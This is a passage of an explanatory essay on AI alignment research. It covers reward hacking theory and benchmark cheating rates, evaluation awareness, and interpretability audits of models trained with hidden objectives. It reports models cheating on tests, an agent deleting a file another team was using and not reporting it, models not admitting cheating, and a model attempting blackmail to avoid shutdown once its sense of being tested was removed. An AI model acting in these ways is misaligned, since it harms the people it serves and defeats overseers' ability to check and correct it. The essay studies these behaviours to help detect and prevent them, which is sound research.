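Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) made famous the case of a boat in a racing game that went around in circles collecting points. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a proof that every optimized agent will do something like this, whatever method its developers use to align it.

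In their model, a task has *N* aspects of quality, and the evaluation measures *K* of them, with *K* less than *N*. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among all *N*. People give aspect *i* the weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the evaluation rewards it with weight *r<sub>i</sub>*. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures aspect } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

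where *λ*, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behavior, as opposed to what people actually want. The theorem says that the agent never puts more effort into an unmeasured aspect than people would want, and usually puts in less, so that the overall result is worse than it could have been.

Suppose a coding agent divides one unit of effort between passing tests and keeping the code secure, but nobody checks security. People care about both equally, and *e* units of effort produce √*e* units of quality. An even split gives the highest total quality, 1.41. If *λ* is ½ and passing tests earns a reward weight of 1, the agent gives tests a weight of 1 and security a weight of ½. It puts 80% of its effort into the tests, and total quality falls to 1.34, a loss of 5%. If *λ* is 0.9, the loss is 23%. The theorem guarantees some loss but doesn't establish whether it is serious.

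Wang and Huang's main result doesn't follow from their axioms alone, which they thought no alignment researcher could deny. The axiom about finite evaluation requires only that the evaluation report fewer numbers than there are aspects of quality. It doesn't restrict how the evaluator calculates them. In the coding example, an evaluator could report the single number √*e*<sub>1</sub> + √*e*<sub>2</sub>. This satisfies the axiom, since there is one number for two aspects, but an agent that maximized it would divide its effort perfectly.

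The proof works because the formula for the agent's weights also assumes that the evaluation gives no credit for some aspects people care about. An evaluator with a single overall score can push the agent in only one direction, as Wang and Huang object, but this is harmless if it is the direction people want. Without the extra assumption, there is no theorem that every evaluation must fail. The result that depends on it is close to what the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 about workers who neglect the parts of a job that their employer can't measure.

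A second theorem concerns agents with many tools. If every pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check, 10 tools require 55 checks (10 for the tools and 45 for the pairs), and 1,000 tools require 500,500. A team that can run ten checks per tool covers everything with 10 tools but only about 2% with 1,000. This is a sensible warning to developers who keep adding tools, but most of the interactions may hardly matter, and a single test of a complete task can cover many at once.

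Wang and Huang mention that formal verification might let an evaluation cover every aspect, though they think this is unrealistic for general AI. Ordinary training could also help. In their formula, the distortion approaches zero as *λ* does, and good alignment training might bring *λ* close to zero. They propose estimating *λ* by comparing an agent's behavior with and without an evaluation, which works only if the agent can't tell when it is being evaluated.

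### How often models cheat

By late 2026, several groups had measured reward hacking in leading models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for 20 models across 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one of these scenarios, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a file another team was still using and didn't report it.

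| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The low cheating rates of the top models are good evidence for ordinary methods. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had a True Name for cheating, yet their models cheat far less than some competitors' models. The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5's estimated rate is 4.1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal also reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

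Measured rates of cheating depend heavily on how people look for it. The US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. When models weren't told not to cheat, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's own files. NIST's figure is a share of logs and the audit's is a share of passes, but that difference can't explain a gap this large.

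In the other runs, the auditors told the models not to cheat. With the sternest warning, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more than before, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test's infrastructure.

Asking models about their behavior isn't reliable either. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of attempted cheating between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs. When UK AISI asked models about these attempts, they didn't consistently admit them, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may be honest misunderstanding of the rules.

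### What a low rate tells us

Even a spotless record says less than it seems to. If a system has a failure rate of *p* on each task, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

so 3,000 clean runs let you say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In a billion uses that still allows up to a million failures. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the tasks people will give the system, and that it behaves the same way in both.

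The second assumption may not hold. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a model may avoid cheating on a programming task only because it expects a grader to notice. That reason disappears when nobody is grading. A cheating rate cannot distinguish this model from one that never considered cheating. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 often considered that it might be in a test. This doesn't mean that the model would behave differently elsewhere, but it makes good test results harder to interpret. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training on rewards can teach an agent to follow safety rules only in situations that resemble alignment training.

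Other agents can also change how a model behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so, and 94% did if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on the next problem (70%, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record). A company that tested its model one agent at a time would have missed this effect.

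### Does alignment training carry over?

The gap between tests and use would matter much less if good behavior in training reliably carried over to new situations. Anthropic has published evidence for and against this.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of training older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas raised the test score but didn't improve the results of separate audits, as Goodhart's law would predict. Other methods worked better. When a model learned to advise people about their ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on the test fell almost to zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did documents about the constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why.

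This result is encouraging for people who think better training can achieve alignment. The models seem to have learned something more general than a list of right answers, and nobody had to define "ethical" for them. But the researchers could recognize the improvement only by running more tests, and the models they tested were weaker than today's.

Jack Lindsey, writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, was less optimistic and said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often affected its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some methods can carry over well while most don't. Researchers lack a way to predict which methods will carry over before trying them.

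Learning one kind of bad behavior can also lead to others. Faisal describes Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior.

### Better tests or formal definitions?

Better tests are an obvious remedy for most of the problems found in 2026. Developers can test agents in teams and try to remove the clues that give a test away. They can also plant loopholes, as Efroni (2026) does in the programming tasks of *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. Because the testers know where the loopholes are, a program can detect when an agent uses one, without a human or another AI having to judge. Efroni also uses the tasks to test whether a warning can prevent kinds of cheating that it doesn't mention. However, developers can only plant loopholes that somebody has thought of.

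None of these studies tested whether a formal definition would have prevented the cheating. They support only part of the argument for agent foundations, the claim that good behavior in a test is weak evidence about behavior in other conditions. The rest depends on a prediction that future systems will search hard enough to find the one plan in a million, and that nobody will be able to undo the result. If so, more tests will not be enough, and developers will need an argument that covers cases they haven't tried. That argument could be based on a formal definition, or perhaps on an explanation of the network's internal workings obtained by auditing them.

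People have also managed without definitions. Wentworth concedes that competition and reputation gave buyers good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets. Similarly, the one-time pad, a cipher that uses each random key only once, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it. But he argues that people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, and that someone without the right definition can't tell which parts of a working design are essential. As with steam engines, though, people could learn from those failures and try again.

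Definitions need testing as well. Wentworth counts a definition as a True Name only if people have shown, by both proof and experiment, that whatever fits it has the properties they expected of the concept. Correlation, for example, is exactly defined in mathematics, but it was the wrong definition to use for keeping a secret.

### What if "human values" has no exact definition?

Mutual information may be a misleadingly easy example. Engineers knew what they meant by a leak, but people disagree about what is good, and a single person's views often conflict. Wentworth hedges by writing of a True Name for human values "insofar as such a thing exists".

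In one simple case it demonstrably doesn't. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. A score *U* that matched all three preferences would have to satisfy

$$U(\text{tea})>U(\text{coffee})>U(\text{water})>U(\text{tea})$$

which is impossible. Whoever writes the definition has to overrule one of the preferences, and mathematics doesn't say which. Asking the person may not settle it. If the AI acts on what people want now, it inherits their inconsistencies. If it aims at whatever they will approve of afterwards, it has a reason to change their minds.

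Wentworth suggests looking for a pointer, a procedure that leads to the right values without anyone writing them down. He compares it to a competitive market, where nobody has to define a good nail because the factories whose nails buyers like stay in business. A pointer could be simple even if the values aren't. But a market works this way only while buyers can judge the product and no seller can control the market, and a very capable AI might violate both conditions. Economists know what conditions a market needs, but nobody yet knows what conditions a procedure for learning human values would need.

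Researchers could also define something narrower, such as whether a system lets its operators switch it off. That question is much clearer than whether the system does good, and people who disagree about ethics might still agree on the answer. Wentworth lists corrigibility as a possible substitute for a definition of human values, but even corrigibility is hard to define exactly, as the shutdown problem shows.

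## Is studying trained networks the only tractable route?

Some people accept that good test results are weak evidence but still think agent foundations is the wrong response. They say that if behavior can mislead, researchers should examine the inside of the networks to find out what they compute. The strong version of this objection is that no other kind of research has a realistic chance of making advanced AI safe in time.

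### The objection

Developers make advanced AI by training networks. MIRI once looked for a replacement for gradient descent, the standard training procedure, but today's leading language models are still trained with it. A theory of agents is therefore useful only if it describes trained networks, and it may not. AIXI has an explicit goal, separate from its beliefs, but training doesn't require a network to have that structure. A language model might be a large collection of habits that add up to purposeful behavior only in familiar situations. A theorem that assumes a goal and a set of beliefs would still be correct, but it wouldn't apply to that model.

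Work on networks also gives quick feedback. A researcher who thinks part of a network detects French can switch it off and see whether the model can still process French. Someone with a mistaken definition of agency might not discover the mistake for ten years.

Ten years may be too long. Soares, who supports the theoretical work, guessed that research like Kosoy's would take a century at the pace of the past decade. By contrast, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wants Anthropic's interpretability team to do work that helps with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

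Suppose a theory of agents has a 50% chance of arriving in time, a 50% chance of describing trained networks if it does, and a 50% chance of being used by developers if it does both. With these made-up numbers, its overall chance of helping is one in eight. Research on trained networks also faces hurdles, since its explanations have to be right and stay right as models become more capable, and developers have to act on them. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how well that research has done so far.

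### How researchers look inside

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's abilities well enough to achieve practical goals. "Mechanistic" means that an explanation should refer to the network's actual parts.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's activity for a given token is a long list of numbers, *h*. Researchers look for a direction *v* in the space of such lists for which *v* · *h* is large when a particular concept is present. They then check what activates the direction and how it affects the output.

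That much could still be a coincidence, so the next step is to intervene. If *v* has length 1, researchers can remove the direction by replacing the activity with

$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v$$

or strengthen it by adding a multiple of *v*. If the model's behavior then changes in the way they predicted, they have evidence that the direction is one of its causes. Researchers who work out how several such parts feed into one another have found a circuit.

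*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, has a good example. Its researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small nudge to the activity at one layer changes the final layer, for the current token and all later ones, and averages the result over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]\qquad(t'\ge t)$$

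Multiplying *h* by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> and applying the model's output step gives a ranked list of the words that this activity tends to make the model produce sooner or later, whether or not it produces them this time.

The researchers used the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read the emails, words such as "leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the lens, along with "fake" and "fictional". In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail.

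The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "benchmark" and related words. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, or 7%. By the 3/*n* rule, 180 runs without blackmail would have suggested a failure rate below 1.7%, but only for a model that usually suspected a test. The model still refused in most of the altered runs, reasoning that blackmail is wrong.

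This is strong evidence for looking inside trained networks, because the original runs alone would not have revealed the problem. The researchers also did this without a theory of what it means to recognize a test, using a list of words and a way to delete them.

### The hidden-objective audit

A problem is harder to find when you don't know what it is. Researchers practice this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behavior and another group, or an AI agent, tries to discover it.

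In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) planted a goal that concerned the training process. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues taught a model that reward models have certain fixed biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide this from users. The researchers then tested whether teams could discover the goal, some with only black-box access and others able to examine the model's internals.

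Anthropic's researchers later tried the Jacobian lens on the same model. They read the lens at the start of the model's replies and looked for the words "reward" and "bias" among the top 25. Both appeared consistently, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither appeared for any prompt in a similar model without the planted objective. Neither word appeared in the model with the objective when it was read with the logit lens, an older tool that relies on the assumption that every layer represents things in the same way as the final layer.

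This is impressive, but the researchers already knew the answer. An auditor who didn't would have seen "reward" and "bias" listed alongside "assistant", "bot" and "prompt", and would have had to guess that the first two mattered. Anthropic's researchers also accept that a well-practiced bad behavior might run automatically, without passing through the part of the network that the lens can read.

### Looking inside compared with asking questions

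One model can't show which auditing methods work best in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors. They used 14 behaviors, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country, and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each one in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing the behavior, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator then had 16 attempts at each model. After each attempt it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if one of them was right.

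| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper AI | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's next message, written by a helper AI | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's reply, written by a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

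The three best tools treat the model as a black box. The five tools that look inside the model helped with only one group, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession. They made little difference for models trained on example conversations. An investigator with the honesty tool did worse than one with no tool.

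Some of this reflects the investigator's skill. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes ignored good evidence from a tool or failed to work out what it meant. Outside methods also have an advantage when a model still reveals its secret in what it writes. That advantage shrank when the models had learned from example conversations, and largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confession.

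In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for leaks directly. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule about ten facts. For example, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. In a third of the set-ups, the model learned to explain its rule correctly. In another third it learned no explanation, and in the rest it learned to give a confident explanation involving entirely different facts. An AI auditor saw ten answers and had to predict the others.

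Asking the model to explain its answer worked at least as well as any tool that examines the model's internals, as long as the explanations were true. When explanations were missing or false, the best of these tools, which measure how sensitive the answer is to each fact, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Most of the others, including several popular ones, gave no reliable benefit because they mainly reflected which facts the model was reading about rather than which ones decided its answer.

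Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what looking inside can add. Let *Y* be the model's next answer, *X* the new question, *D* the answers already seen, *V* the model's own explanation and *W* the inside tool's output. Then

$$\text{gain in accuracy}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

where *I* is the mutual information between the tool's output and the answer, given everything else the auditor knows. (The formula counts information in natural units, each about 1.44 bits.) If the model has already explained its rule truthfully and completely, *I* is zero and so is the gain. An inside tool is most valuable when the model's account is unreliable, which is also when a safety auditor most needs help. But a gain of 3 to 5 points on rules this simple is small.

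Newer tools may do better. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. This model matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three secret-keeping tasks. Its lead over earlier tools that read internal activity was sometimes modest. On one task, for example, it reached 59% accuracy compared with 52%.

All these comparisons use planted secrets. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), results can vary a lot with the planting method, and it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviors will also find ones that arise on their own.

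### Can interpretability become reliable?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the optimistic case. He pointed out that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model into revealing dangerous information and that developers can find each one only by trying it. If they could see what a model knows, they might be able to block all the tricks systematically. This resembles the argument for definitions, since Amodei also wants to cover cases that nobody has tested. He set Anthropic the goal of being able to detect most problems in its models through interpretability by 2027.

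Less than two weeks later, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, published a much less hopeful view. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) doubted that any current approach, including interpretability, would produce highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems. Nanda still thought interpretability was worth funding as one layer of defense among several.

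A second layer helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. If behavioral tests miss a deceptive model 20% of the time and a check of the model's internals also misses 20%, the two together miss only 4% if their failures are independent, but still 20% if they fail on the same models. Nanda also complained that people who call interpretability the only reliable way to catch deception hold black-box methods to a stricter standard than interpretability. The same could be said of anyone who dismisses both because neither offers a guarantee, unless they have a method that offers one.

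In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposed working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring progress by experiment. In a talk that week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet could tell it was in a test, in which adding a direction to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods. The podcast host Robert Wiblin summarized Nanda's position as the view that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

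*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the change. It argues that if methods that look inside a network have to outscore black-box methods, the research that survives will be whatever scored well, even if nobody understands the network any better. This is Goodhart's law applied to a research field. However, a team without such scores could easily keep believing wrong explanations, and Zhong and colleagues found that several popular tools were no help on a task where the right answer was known.

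Anthropic's team has moved the same way. Its main goal used to be to fully understand how networks work, but Lindsey now prioritizes catching and explaining bad behavior in current models. One reason is that models may be getting harder to monitor from the outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

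### Are single neurons readable after all?

While the two teams were lowering their ambitions, other researchers were finding that networks might be easier to read than anyone had thought.

A neuron is one of the basic units of a network and contributes one number to the network's activity. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) concluded that neurons are not natural units for people to study when trying to understand a network, because many respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

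The usual explanation was superposition, meaning that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across several of them. Two neurons, for instance, can store three concepts:

$$A=(1,0),\qquad B=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad C=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If only *A* is present, comparing the activity with each pattern gives 1 for *A* and −½ for the others, so the rest of the network can tell which it is. The cost is that the first neuron is involved in all three concepts, and if all three occur together they cancel out. To untangle such patterns, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activity *h* from a few items in a long list of directions *d<sub>i</sub>*. It minimizes

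$$\Bigl\|h-\sum_i a_i d_i\Bigr\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|a_i|$$

where *a<sub>i</sub>* is how much of each direction it uses, and the second term penalizes using many at once.

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this detour was mostly unnecessary. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these halves have one main job and about another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

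Apparently random mixtures were often concepts that grew in stages. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how weak a response must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits directly through neurons and found that the resulting circuits needed no more parts than those built from a sparse autoencoder's directions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking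 software and one about the Gospels. Both times it pushes the model toward the word "John", since the answers are John the Ripper and the apostle John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

A network can be hard to follow as a whole even when each part is readable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reported that a model can do almost as well on each token with only a small share of its neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. People therefore have more neurons to read as models grow, although AI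 agents can now do much of the reading.

Readable neurons have already been useful for safety. In Part 2 of their work, Shone and Dunlap examined methods that developers use to make a model forget dangerous information. Most appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. The neurons also helped an auditor find planted behaviors, though they were usually worse at spotting harmful text than ordinary classifiers trained on labeled examples.

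These findings make Nanda's pessimism seem less justified than it did in 2025, particularly about the technical barriers to understanding a network. They don't yet contradict his main claim, since nobody has used neurons, or anything else inside a network, to show that a leading model is free of deception.

### Would researchers recognize a goal if they found one?

People who work on agent foundations can accept all of this and still say that it lacks an account of what would count as a goal or a deception, which you need in order to find either one in a network.

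In the model with the planted objective, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of answers, but a network can represent something without pursuing it. The lens might show the same words in a model that had only read a lot about biased reward models. Someone could remove the corresponding directions and see whether the model stops adding chocolate to recipes. If it does, the directions help to cause the behavior, but the behavior could still be a habit with no goal behind it. The difference matters because a model with a goal may find new ways to achieve it when the old ones stop working.

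In an auditing game, the person who planted the secret can say whether the auditor has found it, but nobody can do that for a goal that arose by itself during training. The auditor then needs another way to tell when the search is over, and a list of suspicious words doesn't provide one.

Biology is a problem for this argument because biologists have often found things without being able to define them. In 1913, forty years before anyone knew the structure of DNA, Alfred Sturtevant drew the first map of genes on a chromosome. He knew genes only by their effects, such as white eyes or short wings in fruit flies. But he could measure how often parents' combinations of traits were split up in their offspring, and he reasoned that this happens more often when the genes are farther apart. If gene *B* lies between *A* and *C*, and *A* and *B* separate in 1% of offspring and *B* and *C* in 3%, then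 *A* and *C* should separate in about 4%. Predictions like this worked well over short distances, so a rough concept of a gene was enough when combined with a good experiment.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites Newton and Darwin to argue the opposite. Neither could have said in advance how his theory would change the world, and the commenter doubts that they would have got far by considering only plans likely to produce results within ten years. This is a fair criticism of choosing research by its short-term use. But Darwin is an awkward example for anyone who wants definitions first, because he explained where species come from without an agreed definition of "species". He wrote in *On the Origin of Species* that no definition had satisfied all naturalists, yet "every naturalist knows vaguely what he means" by the word.

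However, a trained network can change in response to an auditor's measurements, whereas genes didn't change in response to Sturtevant's. If developers use a deception detector during training and penalize whatever it flags, training may remove the deception or change it into a form that the detector misses. A rough concept is most likely to fail under this kind of pressure, as Wentworth's argument about True Names would predict. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some detectors out of training, but if they keep discarding models that fail a hidden check, they are still selecting for models that pass it.

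Medicine faces a similar problem with bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. No drug works forever, but doctors have kept most infections under control by finding new drugs and limiting the use of old ones. This was possible because a failed drug usually killed only some patients, which left time to find another. The comparison therefore depends on whether people will get a second chance with AI.

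### Explaining a network by estimating its behavior

Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes a position between the two camps. It studies neural networks but wants a formal standard for what counts as explaining one. That standard comes from its work on estimating a network's behavior from its weights, where an explanation counts if it makes such an estimate possible.

A single artificial neuron is simple enough to show the idea. Suppose it receives two independent inputs that follow a standard bell curve, multiplies them by weights of 3 and 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average output follows directly from the weights:

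$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\;3x_1+4x_2)\bigr]=\frac{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 1.99$$

An estimate based on 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.3, and reducing the error to 0.03 would take 10,000 inputs. Calculating from the weights has a much greater advantage for rare events. The chance that the output exceeds 30, which can again be calculated from the weights, is about one in a billion. Someone testing random inputs would need about a billion to see it happen once.

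The calculation becomes hard when neurons feed into one another, because their outputs are related. Suppose one neuron outputs max(0, *x*) and another outputs max(0, −*x*). They are never active together, so their product is always 0. An estimate that treated them as independent would multiply their averages, about 0.40 each, and get 0.16. Correcting it requires noticing that the second neuron receives the negative of the first one's input. For ARC, an explanation consists of facts like this one, which correct a simple estimate by accounting for structure it ignored.

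It isn't obvious that every surprising behavior has such an explanation. In 2025, ARC published a conjecture about this, using simple reversible circuits in place of networks. Each circuit turns a string of 3*n* bits into another string of the same length. Consider the inputs that end in *n* zeros. For a random circuit, the number of these whose output also ends in *n* zeros should be about

$$2^{2n}\times 2^{-n}=2^n$$

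With *n* = 10, that is about a thousand. If the number were zero for some circuit, that would be an extraordinary coincidence unless the circuit's structure prevented such outputs. ARC conjectured that whenever the number is zero, there is a structural reason short enough to write down and easy enough for a fixed program to check. The conjecture also requires the program to reject any supposed reason for 99% of random circuits. Testing every input would show whether the number is zero, but this is feasible only for small circuits. If the conjecture is false, some networks may behave in surprising ways for no reason that anyone could find and check, which would be a problem for interpretability as well as for ARC.

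This approach could avoid having to define deception. In Christiano's example of an AI that might tamper with its cameras, the explanation for why the video normally looks good could be that good things happen in front of the camera. If a new plan produces good-looking video for some other reason, that explanation no longer fits, and the system can raise an alarm even if nobody has specified in advance what tampering looks like. But a harmless plan might also work for a new reason, so people would still have to decide which alarms matter.

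ARC's program is more closely tied to real AI than most of agent foundations, since its theory is about neural networks from the start. But its conjecture about matching the accuracy of sampling covers only networks with random weights. If ARC can't extend its methods to trained networks, it won't be able to explain the models in use, even though it will have an exact standard for explanations.

### The word "only"

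Studying trained networks is tractable. Researchers can run an experiment and learn within days that they were wrong. They have also discovered things that nobody had seen from the models' behavior alone, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 will sometimes blackmail when it does not classify the situation as a test.

The claim that nothing else is tractable is harder to defend, because theorists do solve some of the problems they set themselves. For example, logical uncertainty had no satisfactory answer in 2014, but theorists had an algorithm for it two years later. Doubting that such results will ever help with a real AI is an objection to their relevance, not their tractability.

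A more careful critic could say that only research on networks is likely to help before somebody builds a system that nobody can correct. That depends on how much time is left, which neither side knows. If only a few years are left, a theory of agents will probably come too late, and a tool that catches some bad behavior is more useful than an incomplete definition. But interpretability has the same deadline, and Nanda doesn't expect current methods to become reliable enough for superintelligent systems.

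Theory and the study of trained networks also overlap more than the objection assumes. Zhong and colleagues used mutual information, a concept from the 1940s, to work out when a tool that looks inside a network can help at all. Nanda's case for several layers of defense also supports keeping some theorists at work, since they are likely to make different mistakes from experimenters.

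## Can its claims be tested on existing AI systems?

Alex Altair doesn't run experiments, the usual scientific safeguard against mistaken theories. In *Agent foundations*, an August 2025 essay on method, Altair describes reading mathematics books, "pacing around thinking really hard", and trying to formulate and prove theorems. Altair finds being asked which experiments come next as odd as being asked for a soldered prototype.

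Altair is interested in powerful agents, and argues that none exist yet and that building one to see what it does would be too dangerous. Altair also thinks current models don't display the phenomenon of interest.

The other reason is that the field lacks understanding, not data. Chemists needed a lot of data because everyday observations fit many theories of matter. AI researchers already know the underlying laws, namely the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know what follows from them. Altair compares the answers to the truth of an unproved conjecture, which the axioms already settle though nobody has worked it out.

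However, experiments are sometimes necessary even when the laws are known. Aircraft designers know the laws of airflow and still use wind tunnels, because turbulence is hard to calculate. Altair also cites cosmologists, who worked out the history of the universe without being able to intervene in it, but they could still observe it. In 1948 theorists predicted that the early universe had left faint radiation everywhere, and the idea won wide acceptance only after radio astronomers detected that radiation in the 1960s.

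### Humans and current models as test cases

The longest reply to *Agent foundations* came from an anonymous critic, who pointed out that researchers already have agents to study. Humans are intelligent and pursue goals some of the time, and anyone can query a language model cheaply and repeatedly. The critic saw no reason to trust Altair's theory about the first dangerous AI if it applies to neither. The critic quoted Soares, who expects the first minds people build to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. A theory too tidy for humans and language models may be too tidy for that AI as well.

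The critic also pointed out that theorists can't work out by thinking alone how far the models we want to align behave like agents. People behave like agents in some ways and not in others, and a good theory should let us predict which.

Such tests could be useful even before a theory is finished. Altair already checks definitions of optimization against examples, and a trained network could be added to them. A definition that gave an absurd answer for a chess program would have a serious flaw, even if it worked well for superintelligence.

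Altair replied that "experiments" had referred to things like running code, not to all contact with reality. After a little more than three years of work, Altair had no theory ready to check and thought it might take a few more years to produce one. Once a theory makes strong claims, Altair intends to look for concrete ways to apply it.

Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, which studies phenomena at energies no experiment can reach. Altair called this a misconception and said the aim is a theory that makes "testable predictions about current and near-future systems". Showell asked to see some of these predictions. Agent foundations may be even further from testing than string theory, since string theorists have equations from which they can try to calculate the masses of known particles, while Altair is still looking for the right definitions.

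Cole Wyeth, who has worked with Hutter on AIXI, expected language models to be reasonably good, without extra training, at predicting the output of random programs drawn with AIXI's preference for short ones, and apparently they are. This prediction comes from the theory of ideal agents, but Wyeth called the evidence "very loose", and people with other theories could also expect a good general predictor to do well.

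### Beliefs with a shape

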